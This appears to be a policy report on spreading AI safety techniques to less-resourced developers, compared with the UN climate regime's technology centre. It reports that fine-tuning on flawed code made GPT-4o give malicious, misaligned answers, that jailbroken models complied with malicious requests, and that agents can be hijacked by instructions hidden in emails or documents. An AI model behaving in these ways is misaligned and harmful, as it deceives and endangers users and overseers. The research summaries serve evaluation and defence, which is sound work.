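Safety improved most in languages with plentiful data. On MultiJail, an existing set of harmful prompts, failures fell by 40–60% in languages such as English and Spanish, but typically by only 15–30% in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. A variant that corrects one shared set of heads for all languages shows the same pattern. Averaged over the four models, it cut the failure rate from 29% to 13% in the five best-resourced languages and from 26% to 17% in the three least-resourced.

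*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* overstates the results, at least for the shared variant, when it reports better safety across all languages. On the team's own test set, one of the four models became less safe in five of the 12 languages. The original paper is also inconsistent about failure rates before the correction. Its text puts them often above 60% in the least-resourced languages, but its table for the shared variant lists none above 52%. The ranking of languages by failure rate is therefore more believable than the exact rates.

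These results also call for caution because an AI judge, GPT-4o, scored the answers, and the joint tests found other AI judges unreliable in Telugu. A low failure rate can also simply mean that a model can't speak the language. Before any correction, the Mistral model failed on 35% of the harmful prompts in English but only 5% in Telugu. In the institutes' second test, a model asked in Telugu about someone's parentage produced nonsense about a village in the United States and a film career. Such nonsense is harmless in a narrow sense, but the model's answers will make more sense as its Telugu improves, and the missing safeguard may then start to matter.

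Another option is to retrain models on local judgements. *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (2024) collected preferences from annotators of different cultures and found that training small models on these preferences significantly reduced culturally harmful answers. This addresses harms that a generic toxicity score can miss, such as a polite answer that belittles a local custom. The method needs annotators from each culture, so the procedure spreads more easily than a finished dataset.

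Correcting a fact in one language often fails to correct it in others. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) tested two methods of editing facts in models with 7 billion parameters, using about 550 edits from each of two datasets. On one dataset, edits made in English worked 35–57% of the time when the researchers asked in German, Spanish, Italian or French, but 1% of the time or less in Tamil and Kannada. Part of the gap came from the specialised Tamil and Kannada models, in which even edits made and tested in the same language worked less than half the time. Still, a provider that corrects a wrong drug dose in English can't assume that the model will give the right dose in Tamil.

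### Fine-tuning and the loss of safety training

A developer who works only in English can also lose a model's safety training by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that produce refusals. The new examples are usually helpful answers with few refusals among them, so little in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its safety training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a popular public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then tested it with 330 harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to about 16%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers can fine-tune only through the company's interface, the rate rose from about 5% to more than 30%. Adding safety examples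 to the training data reduced the increase but did not eliminate it.

Later work found a stranger version of the problem in a newer, stronger model. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a class. Few developers would choose such data on purpose, and the questions were likely to expose the effect. But the result means that testing a fine-tuned model only on its new subject is not enough. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on appointment records should also rerun its general safety tests.

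Researchers have also looked for protection that survives retraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the models' training data. To test the protection, they then retrained the models on up to 300 million tokens of such material, over as many as 10,000 steps. Filtering had the tenfold advantage over defences added later that Bengio and colleagues cite, and the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

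This is probably the most encouraging durability result for small developers, because they get the protection when they download the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clinic records or crop prices is also much less likely to restore the missing knowledge than training on biological threats. But the test used only 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and even a single old A100 chip could do that much retraining in a little over a day. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the protection would withstand a well-funded attacker.

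The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Because filtering works by withholding knowledge, it offers much less protection against harms that need no special knowledge, such as flattery, harassment or help with a simple fraud. Results from such small models may not carry over to much larger ones, which could infer some of the missing material.

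### Passing the tests and still doing harm

Even a safeguard that still works after translation and retraining may address the wrong danger. Orembo (2026), of the policy institute Research ICT Africa, argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* that frontier tests measure what a model can do, while many harms in Africa come from how institutions deploy it. A model could therefore pass every frontier test and still cause harm once deployed. Orembo's examples include credit scoring that quietly excludes informal workers and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal.

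The argument depends on the claim that a transparency report does some good where courts, regulators and journalists can act on what it reveals, but may change nothing without them. Orembo also cites the UN panel's preliminary report, which described machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides, an error that tests about bioweapons or deception would not find.

The frontier tests are still useful. Orembo calls frontier risks legitimate and asks for international benchmarks to include African languages and settings. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends mostly on its parameters, which are the same in Lagos and London. If a competent institute has tested an open-weight model for this, developers everywhere can use the result, at least until they retrain the model. But they can't borrow a result on whether the model translates prescriptions correctly into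 Yoruba.

Some of the missing tests would be cheap. If a model translates 300 randomly chosen medicine labels without a mistake, its developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Checking the translations would cost $250 at five minutes a label and $10 an hour. For a small health service, I think this would be better value than another test of frontier dangers, but that depends on whether someone upstream has already tested for those dangers.

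Orembo's list includes other harms that no model test can detect. When a welfare claimant can't appeal a decision, the problem lies with the ministry, and more accurate software would only make such cases rarer. Someone has to examine the whole service, including who can overrule the system and how quickly. Spreading evaluation tools, safeguards and alignment methods would help with that only indirectly.

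### Which techniques travel best?

The institutes ran Moonshot, Singapore's free testing toolkit, in every language of their second and third tests, and repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. Fine-tuning a model doesn't affect the testing software.

I would put filtering the training data second. The protection stays with the model wherever it is used and is hard to remove by accident. But it covers only certain kinds of dangerous knowledge, and a filter that uses a list of English terms would presumably miss the same material in other languages.

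Third, separate filters on requests and answers work with almost any model and keep working when a developer fine-tunes it, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch them off. Their performance across languages depends heavily on the product. In the comparison by Lenin and colleagues, OpenAI's filter performed only slightly worse outside English, while Llama Guard 4's performance dropped sharply.

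Test questions and AI judges rank lower because their results mean little in a new language without help from native speakers. Questions about dangerous scientific knowledge need less adaptation than questions about privacy, law or manners.

Alignment training comes last. Its effects can weaken in a language the trainers neglected, or after fine-tuning on harmless data, and the developer may not notice because the model still answers ordinary questions well. A team with local preference data can still benefit from the method, but it has to test the model again after each round of training, in every language its users speak.

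## What makes a developer adopt safety techniques once they are available?

Advocates of spreading safety techniques disagree about whether developers mainly lack a reason to adopt them or the means to do so, such as computing power, skills and test material. The evidence suggests that companies with money mainly lack a reason. Small developers often lack both a reason and the means.

### Who pays and who gains

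Suppose a safety technique costs a developer C, including staff time and lost sales, and lowers the chance of a serious failure by Δp. A failure would cause losses of D for the developer and E for everyone else. Ignoring any extra sales the technique brings, the developer gains from it if Δp × D > C, while society gains if Δp × (D + E) > C. Free tools and training lower C, and laws, customers and insurers can raise D.

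The Nairobi team in the costed example would pay $2,747 for its test. Suppose a dangerous answer would cost the team $50,000 in lost funding and cost patients $500,000. The test would then save the team money only if it lowered the chance of such an answer by more than about 5.5 percentage points, but society would gain from any reduction above about 0.5 points. If the reduction falls between those figures, a team that considers only its own budget will skip a test that would benefit society. A $2,000 grant towards the test would lower the team's threshold to about 1.5 points, so better access can partly make up for a weak incentive.

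By this reckoning, developers have a fairly good reason to adopt a filter on requests and answers. It blocks the kind of answer that users screenshot and post online, so the company whose name is on the product gets much of the benefit. The main drawback for the company is that the filter also turns away some honest users. Llama Guard 3, one such filter, spread widely without any transfer programme, although downloads don't prove that developers turned it on.

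Developers have little reason to adopt tests for dangerous abilities. Customers won't pay more for an appointment assistant because its developer tested it for knowledge of pathogens. A bad result could delay the release, and a written record of it could help someone sue the developer. Most of the harm from a misused model would fall on people other than the developer and its customers, and a small company can't lose more than it owns, so even strict liability would leave D far below the damage.

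Alignment training can teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Developers need no encouragement to train models to follow instructions, because this makes the models more useful. They have less commercial incentive to train refusals, which can annoy customers. A company can therefore be very good at alignment methods and still use them mostly to make its models follow instructions.

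Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) are more optimistic about the commercial value of safety. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, they argue that trust brings users and foreign investment. Their example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, whose security reassured customers and helped it spread. But M-PESA's customers could see whether their money had arrived, whereas a clinic's patients can't tell whether anyone tested its chatbot for rare errors, let alone checked whether it gives help with weapons. The argument is strongest for harms that customers notice, though an independent certificate might extend it to some that they don't.

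### What the larger open-weight developers have adopted

Several companies with plenty of money and engineers don't use the whole range of safety techniques, or at least don't publish the results. This suggests that lack of access isn't the main obstacle to adoption.

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The timing matters for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

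The count probably makes adoption look worse than it is. The companies may have tested privately, and an average of 95 releases per company must include many minor versions. The count also goes back to 2021, when safety reports were rare everywhere. A fairer measure would compare only each company's best model from the past year with American and European ones.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, makes a comparison closer to that in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The highest possible score was 4.3.

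| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | C- | F | D- |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms, an area that includes standard safety benchmarks and user privacy, but both failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. This is roughly what one would expect if companies weigh the burdens and benefits to themselves. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Neither nationality nor lack of funds explains the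 low scores, since xAI and Mistral failed too.

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor practice from poor transparency. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't return its survey, and returning it is one of the indicators. Another is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the people who run the index. However, the reviewers included the head of a Beijing safety institute, and all of them received an explanation of Chinese rules.

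Chinese companies have published more since then. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Tencent had released an 81-page document on its Hy4 model with independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of its newest Kimi model, and Z.ai had carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages.

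Free testing tools had been available for a year or more by then, so better access doesn't explain much of the change. Thorbecke points to debates abroad and to pressure at home, where officials had announced plans for AI legislation and a September policy framework had added loss of control to its list of risks. The models had also become more capable, which gave developers more reason to worry about them. The timing fits an explanation based on incentives, but it isn't enough to separate the effects of these causes.

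The Chinese state had begun testing models earlier. In July 2025 CAICT, a government-affiliated research academy, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT anonymizes most of the names in its published results. Regulators can act on such results, but customers can't use them to choose a safer model, so the tests put little commercial pressure on a careless company. A year later the authorities started work on a national safety benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and invented answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

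### What American government tests found

The most detailed outside tests of Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (Digital Watch, *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*). The American models did better on nearly all of them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

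CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more mixed picture of what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. The testers downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of 10 long tasks that involved building working attacks on software without the malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

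GLM-5.2 did much better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked, and the model appeared more robust than other open-weight models to attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it. Z.ai may have worked harder on this protection because hijacking harms its paying customers, whereas help with a pathogen harms strangers, but one model is weak evidence for that.

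These comparisons call for caution for several reasons. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, called the 2025 results an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In the 2026 safeguard tests, the American models ran with their companies' extra filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any filters Z.ai might use on its own service. This is a fair test of what someone gets by downloading the weights, but not of Z.ai's service. The samples were also small, so even with no refusals in 10 tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as 26%. Still, CAISI published findings favourable to GLM-5.2 and reproduced some of Z.ai's reported results, which makes simple bias less likely.

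Developers of weaker models can argue that they need fewer tests for extreme dangers, but not for long, because their models may be only months behind the frontier. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. But CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro only about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability, and GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of an Anthropic model released only four months earlier.

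Z.ai published its own coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber abilities, agent security or safeguards. The price of testing doesn't explain the lack of published safety results, because the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock market value of about $65 billion by July 2026.

### Developers who lack the means as well

Conditions are different in poorer countries. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report by Dias for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, draws partly on interviews with 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. They described shortages of almost everything that testing requires.

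The same testing cost is a much larger burden for a small developer than for a large one. Running HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University, on 30 models cost $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors for the open ones. At the $16.67 an hour used in the Nairobi example, the total is about $363,000, or $12,000 per model. That per-model cost is around 0.01% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, but more than four times the cost of the Nairobi team's entire test.

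Public money is scarce too. Dias puts the initial budgets for AI safety at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $65 million for the British institute in 2025. Trained people often emigrate for better pay. Certification bodies lack the staff to cover AI, and standards that demand too many formal credentials could drive out existing local testers.

Some obstacles are legal. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, wanted to test AI systems with local people's data, but data protection laws in Kenya and neighbouring countries restricted how it could move and use that data. It resorted to training models on data that stayed on local devices, combined with blockchain cryptography. This was difficult and expensive, and anonymising the data might have protected people just as well at much lower cost. Neither a free testing toolkit nor a stronger wish to test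 would have solved this problem.

The interviewees also described weak demand for AI assessments. Most developing countries have no law requiring them, and many officials see regulation as a threat to adoption. There are also few local developers to buy assessments voluntarily. One interviewee said that the companies paying for them were mainly those with international clients, because of foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. This is one person's opinion, and people who assess AI for a living benefit from more demand for their work, but it is plausible because exporters already have to satisfy their foreign customers.

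The two shortages probably make each other worse. Where few companies pay for tests, few people train as testers, and tests stay expensive. If a country made testing compulsory tomorrow, many developers would have nobody competent to hire. The Nigerian healthcare organisation that wanted a benchmark but didn't know what to measure already had a reason to test, and needed help. Lack of access is the main obstacle for developers like that, but it is a poor explanation for adoption decisions at Z.ai, xAI or Mistral.

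### Which developers the rules reach

Laws can create demand directly, as the ozone treaty's binding duties did, but the main American laws on frontier AI don't cover small developers. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as reference points. The table compares the first two with the EU's AI Act. Its thresholds come from the laws and, for New York, also from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An "operation" is a single arithmetic step in training a model.

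| Law | Developers covered | Treatment of small developers |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Exempt |
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Exempt below that scale. Above it, they must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but only those with revenue over $500 million need a safety framework |
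| EU AI Act | Suppliers of general-purpose models or high-risk applications in the EU, with extra duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Covered, with simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines |

Most less-resourced developers fall far below the computing thresholds. Training one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly a 440th of the EU's threshold and a 4,400th of California's. Adapting an existing model takes much less computation. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

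There is a good case for exempting small companies, because writing and updating a safety framework costs about the same whatever a company earns, and a rule that a large company can easily afford could close a start-up. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are. Z.ai earned $105 million in the year before it released GLM-5.2, about a fifth of New York's $500 million threshold. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate it would first exceed the threshold in 2028. Even then, New York would have to enforce its law against a company in Beijing.

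The Frontier Act, a bill before the US Congress, would set requirements for smaller frontier developers too, though not for the four-person team adapting a model. According to Hashim in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, developers in all three of the bill's size classes would have to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents, and the larger ones would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit.

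Such laws may help small developers indirectly. If a large company has to publish its test results, a clinic that rents the company's model can read them and spend its own money on test questions in Yoruba. But the laws give the clinic no new reason to do this.

The EU's rules on high-risk applications come closer to creating that reason, because they depend on what a system does. Once those duties apply, a four-person company in Lyon that sells credit-scoring software will have to manage risks, test the system and provide for human oversight. So will a company in Nairobi that sells the same software in the EU. For most breaches, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000.

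Developing countries could pass similar laws, but Dias notes that the EU's requirements provoked tariff threats and that most poorer countries couldn't withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. A rule limited to software that government ministries buy might attract less opposition.

### Buyers and insurers

A large buyer can require a test without passing a law. NIST announced that CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI through USAi, a shared federal platform. Companies that want federal contracts therefore have a commercial reason to do well on tests, but the agreement doesn't show that any of them has changed its behaviour.

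Health ministries and charitable funders could do the same on a smaller scale. A $2,747 test would cost less than 3% of a $100,000 contract, and the buyer can include it in the price. The buyer also has to know what to ask for. On their own, buyers will mostly ask about harms to their own users, such as wrong doses, and have little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone attack a stranger.

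Insurance works in a similar way if the insurer charges less to developers that test. Suppose a test reduces the yearly chance of a $200,000 claim by one percentage point. The insurer saves $2,000 a year on average, so even if it passes all of that on to the developer, a $2,747 test doesn't pay for itself in the first year. Insurers also need records of past failures to estimate how much a test reduces claims, and those records are scarce for small AI products. Where courts rarely award damages, a developer has little reason to buy insurance.

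Buyers and insurers have little influence over a company that gives away an open-weight model. Most people who download the model sign no contract and pay nothing, and the victims of misuse may never have heard of it. A hosting service such as Hugging Face could ask for test results before accepting a model, but the developer could publish the weights elsewhere.

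## What did the UN climate regime's technology bodies deliver?

The UN climate regime's technology bodies have given advice and training in more than a hundred countries, and the recipients who answered surveys were fairly satisfied on average. There is little evidence on how much technology people then installed or used. The fullest account is the *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026) from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty that governments agreed in 1992. The report is a study of the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) by the consultancy Ernst & Young (EY).

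### From a treaty duty to a technology centre

Under Article 4.5 of the convention, developed countries must "take all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" the transfer of environmentally sound technologies and know-how, or access to them. This obliges them to try, but it sets no sum, deadline or test of whether they have tried hard enough. Companies own most of the technologies, so governments often can't hand them over, and developed and developing countries have argued about patents since the convention was agreed. Article 4.7 adds that developing countries' own efforts will depend on how well developed countries provide money and technology.

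Officials have to know what a country needs before they transfer technology to it. In a technology needs assessment, the country's government picks sectors such as farming or transport, ranks the technologies that might help, identifies obstacles to using the best ones, and writes an action plan. Obstacles might include an import tariff on pumps or a shortage of mechanics. In 2008, governments launched the Poznan strategic programme, which paid for these assessments and for pilot projects through the Global Environment Facility, an environmental fund.

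An action plan doesn't come with the money to carry it out, and the supply of plans has been unsteady. According to the UNFCCC, countries completed 11 needs assessments in 2022 with "readiness" money from the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for climate projects in developing countries. They completed four in 2023 and one each in 2024 and 2025. UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, had changed its priorities, and the Green Climate Fund had begun to require a national strategy before releasing readiness money.

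The Technology Mechanism followed in 2010. The TEC, its policy committee, studies problems and makes recommendations to governments, while the CTCN answers requests for help. The two funds belong to a separate Financial Mechanism with its own rules and timetables. So the CTCN can advise a ministry on which irrigation system to choose, but the ministry has to apply elsewhere for the money to install it across the country.

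Article 10 of the 2015 Paris Agreement extended the Technology Mechanism to the new agreement and called for support to developing countries without naming an amount. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), governments put a Technology Implementation Programme into operation at the Belém summit (COP30) in November 2025. The programme is too new to have results, but it is meant to help countries carry out the technology priorities they have already identified, which was the weakest part of the earlier arrangements.

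### What happens to a request

A request to the CTCN goes through a national designated entity, the office each government names as its contact point. A ministry, university or company brings a problem to this office, which checks that the proposal fits the national climate plan and sends it on. In UNFCCC's survey, most of the offices that reported how often they were approached said it was only once or twice a year.

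CTCN staff then compare the request with a list of priorities, which the centre's Advisory Board tightened during the review period. If they accept the request, they draw up a response plan, and the centre invites bids for the work from its Network of outside organisations, which had 975 members in 2025. The winning member might write a feasibility study, draft a regulation or run a small pilot. Afterwards, the national office is supposed to make sure somebody uses the result.

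Things can go wrong at every stage. One national office made no requests because its needs, such as software improvements, were too specific and no organisation in the country could do the work. Others complained that Network members had subcontracted work to people who did it badly, or complained of having no say in who was hired. One project covering several countries lacked the money for a planned benchmark, and the team had to do everything online. Another respondent found that the slowest country held up all the others.

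The best outcome is a larger project with its own funding, and the reviewers identified only a few. In Kenya, the Green Climate Fund's Project Preparation Facility supported a project of the Kenya Commercial Bank. Such a facility pays to prepare a project rather than build it, so even this success was still well short of installing equipment. Global Environment Facility projects in Tanzania and Uganda built on priorities from needs assessments.

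The yearly counts suggest that each assistance spends roughly three years in design or under way. From 2021 to 2025, an average of about 98 were in those two stages at any time, and the centre completed about 29 a year. If that balance were steady, each would take 98 / 29, or a little over three years. The true figure may be lower, because in 2022 the number in those stages fell by 82 although the centre completed only 46, so it must have dropped some or changed how it counted them.

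Even two years is a long time for a ministry that needs advice before an election or budget. The reviewers found that some assistance was no longer relevant when it arrived. They traced the delays mainly to UNEP's procedures for choosing consultants and to a staff shortage at the centre, which had high turnover and long periods under interim leaders.

The national offices are also weak. Most understood their role, but they overwhelmingly told the reviewers that they lacked the money and materials for it, as they had in the previous review. Nearly a quarter of the survey invitations sent to national offices (55 of 242) bounced. If the UN itself lacks a working address for an office, a small company in that country will probably struggle to find out whom to ask.

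### How good is the evidence?

Independent reviewers examined the CTCN in 2017 and 2021, and governments renewed the hosting arrangement after each review. The 2026 review covers 2021 to 2025. EY's team read the centre's documents, interviewed 22 people and surveyed national offices, Network members and the local organisations that received assistance.

The interviews were weighted towards people who run or pay for the system. According to UNFCCC's list, the 22 interviewees included current and former CTCN staff, members of its Advisory Board, UN officials, representatives of funds and development banks, and two donors (Denmark and the European Commission). Only four represented national offices in developing countries, and nobody was listed as a beneficiary. EY chose those four from offices that had answered the survey and offered to talk.

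Only 22 beneficiaries completed the survey, along with 57 national offices and 186 Network members. National offices and beneficiaries both rated their satisfaction with technical assistance at an average of 3.2 out of 4. That is a good score, but people who were satisfied, or who hope for more free help, may have been more willing to reply. Some of the percentages are based on very few answers. The reviewers report that 63% of national offices thought assistance to several countries at once worked better than assistance to one, but that was five of the eight offices that answered. The centre had completed only two multi-country projects.

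The review also gives conflicting figures for the split between mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation (coping with climate change). Its main text puts 48% of requests in 2021 under mitigation and 29% under adaptation, and concludes that the centre has since shifted towards adaptation. An annex table gives almost the reverse for 2021, with 49% for adaptation and 23.5% for mitigation, and shows adaptation falling to 31% by 2025. The two sets of figures come from different CTCN and UN documents, which may have classified requests differently. Either way, the shift towards adaptation is not well established.

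The criticisms are more convincing because they keep coming back. The 2021 review made seven recommendations, and six of them reappear in some form in 2026:

- raise more money
- check what happened after assistance ended
- improve dealings with the host organisation
- get Network members more involved
- strengthen national offices
- match technology suppliers with countries that want them

Only the advice to gather better information for the next programme of work is no longer on the list. A terminal evaluation of the joint programme under which UNEP ran the centre with UNIDO, the UN Industrial Development Organization, similarly found that links with other initiatives were patchy. The evaluators advised more contact with UNIDO's field offices.

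### Money and output

The CTCN has assisted 115 countries and responded to more than 450 requests since it began, according to UNEP figures in UNFCCC's *Evaluation of proposals for hosting the Climate Technology Centre* (2026). The table gives the main figures for the five years that EY reviewed.

| Year | Assistances completed | Policies, plans and laws supported | Cash received |
|---|---|---|---|
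| 2021 | 23 | 33 | $12.1 million |
| 2022 | 46 | 34 | $14.2 million |
| 2023 | 25 | 22 | $9.4 million |
| 2024 | 24 | 21 | $4.7 million |
| 2025 | 29 | 68 | $9.8 million |
| Total | 147 | 178 | $50.2 million |

EY concluded that the centre was in line with its target of 30 completed assistances a year. The centre averaged 29.4, but a high total in 2022 raised the average considerably, and it missed the target in the other four years.

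The figure of $4.7 million in cash received in 2024 looks doubtful, because the centre's available funds rose from $20.4 million at the end of 2023 to $32.5 million at the end of 2024. If those balances are right, the centre received at least $12.1 million in 2024, and the five-year total is at least $58 million. That is still less than the British AI Security Institute's $65 million budget for 2025 alone.

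Based on the published figures, the centre spent about $52 million over the five years (its opening balance plus receipts, minus its closing balance). That is about $354,000 for each of the 147 completed assistances. A typical assistance must have cost a good deal less, because the money also paid for training, events, salaries and unfinished work.

The CTCN told governments in every annual report of the period that it lacked money. It depends on voluntary contributions from a few countries, and the UNFCCC's reviewers expect these contributions to shrink. The reviewers put the money raised by the start of 2026 at 66% of a total that they confusingly link to the centre's previous programme. They saw no improvement on the period before. UNEP's administrative rules have made it harder to attract companies and foundations as donors.

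Yet the centre ended 2025 with $21.3 million available, more than twice what it had received that year. It had presumably committed some of this to assistance already in progress. Donors had restricted about half of it to particular uses, down from 85% in 2020, which gives managers much more freedom. The balance suggests that slow procurement and too few staff, as well as a shortage of donations, limit the centre's output, and that extra money wouldn't quickly lead to more assistance.

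In 2025 the centre's assistance supported 68 policies, strategies, plans, laws, agreements and regulations, up from 21 in 2024, although completed assistances rose only from 24 to 29. The centre has reached at least twice its annual target of 10 every year, but a target that low is a weak measure of performance. The count also gives a law that changes how a whole industry works the same weight as a strategy that is never used.

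Attendance at training more than tripled, from 889 participants in 2021 to 3,067 in 2025. Training is probably the cheapest way for a small centre to reach many people, but attendance figures can't show whether an engineer later ran a plant differently. In the survey, the 28 national offices that commented on the centre's training and events were asked whether the effect had lasted. Their answers are the closest thing to evidence on this point, but they come from the people who attended.

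### How much assistance led to working technology?

No one knows what the technology bodies delivered. Only one of the 15 indicators in the reviewers' five-year table mentions deployment. It counts countries "developing/deploying technologies", and there were 39 in 2021 and 44 in 2022. This count combines countries that were developing a technology with countries that were using one, so it doesn't show how many were using one. It also stops in 2022 because the centre changed its reporting the following year.

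Another indicator rates how mature the centre's pipeline of projects seeking finance was. The rating rose one step each year, from "limited" in 2021 to "very strong" in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with EY's finding, in the main text of the UNFCCC review, that work with the two big funds had led to few larger projects. The centre's results had often been hard to fit to the funds' criteria, which kept changing.

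The centre also introduced suppliers to countries. One event in 2024 produced 23 possible matches, but EY found that the centre's matches rarely led to financing or construction. Only 29% of the Network members who answered had formed a partnership with a national office as a result of joining.

One programme, the Adaptation Fund Climate Innovation Accelerator, did better. Through it, the CTCN helped support 25 pilot projects in 23 countries between 2020 and 2025, and these led to $17 million in new funding to expand them. That is an average of $680,000 per pilot, though some may have received nothing. The programme probably did better because the Adaptation Fund could pay for the next step, so an innovator with a successful pilot didn't have to start again with an unfamiliar funder. However, the funding total doesn't measure how many machines are in use.

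The 2021 reviewers asked the centre to check regularly what became of its assistance. The centre presented a follow-up form to its board in 2024 and tested it in 2025, with general use planned for 2026. It attributes the delay to a shortage of money and staff and to the difficulty of the task. For example, if the centre helps a government write building standards and new offices use less electricity five years later, the standards may be the cause, or electricity may have become more expensive.

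The centre could follow up on just a sample, which makes lack of money a weaker excuse. If a visit and a short report cost $20,000, an illustrative but fairly generous figure, 30 follow-ups would cost $600,000, or about 1.2% of the cash received over the five years. If 6 of the 30 cases had led to technology in use, the estimate for all 147 would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The sample would show whether such success was rare or common, though it wouldn't prove that the CTCN deserved the credit.

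### Too little transfer or too little money?

The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, objected in June 2026 that official reporting doesn't show whether technology has been transferred. Third World Network, an advocacy group, complained the same year that the system counts workshops instead of outcomes. EY's evidence largely supports both complaints. Most of the Climate Technology Centre's indicators count events, participants, members or documents, which don't show whether equipment such as pumps is running.

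Defenders can reply that governments gave the centre the job of advising, not installing pumps, and that about $10 million a year, or about $87,000 for each of the 115 countries it has helped, wouldn't buy much equipment. On this view, the centre should be judged on whether it produces good plans and competent officials, and the funds, banks and governments that come afterwards are responsible for the failure to build on them.

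EY's overall judgement is closer to this second view. The reviewers found the assistance highly relevant to countries' needs, generally effective, and strong value for money given the budget. National offices had said in an earlier UN survey that many recommendations went on to shape national policies or planned projects. The benefits were mostly in planning and regulation, and depended on whether countries could continue the work after the experts left.

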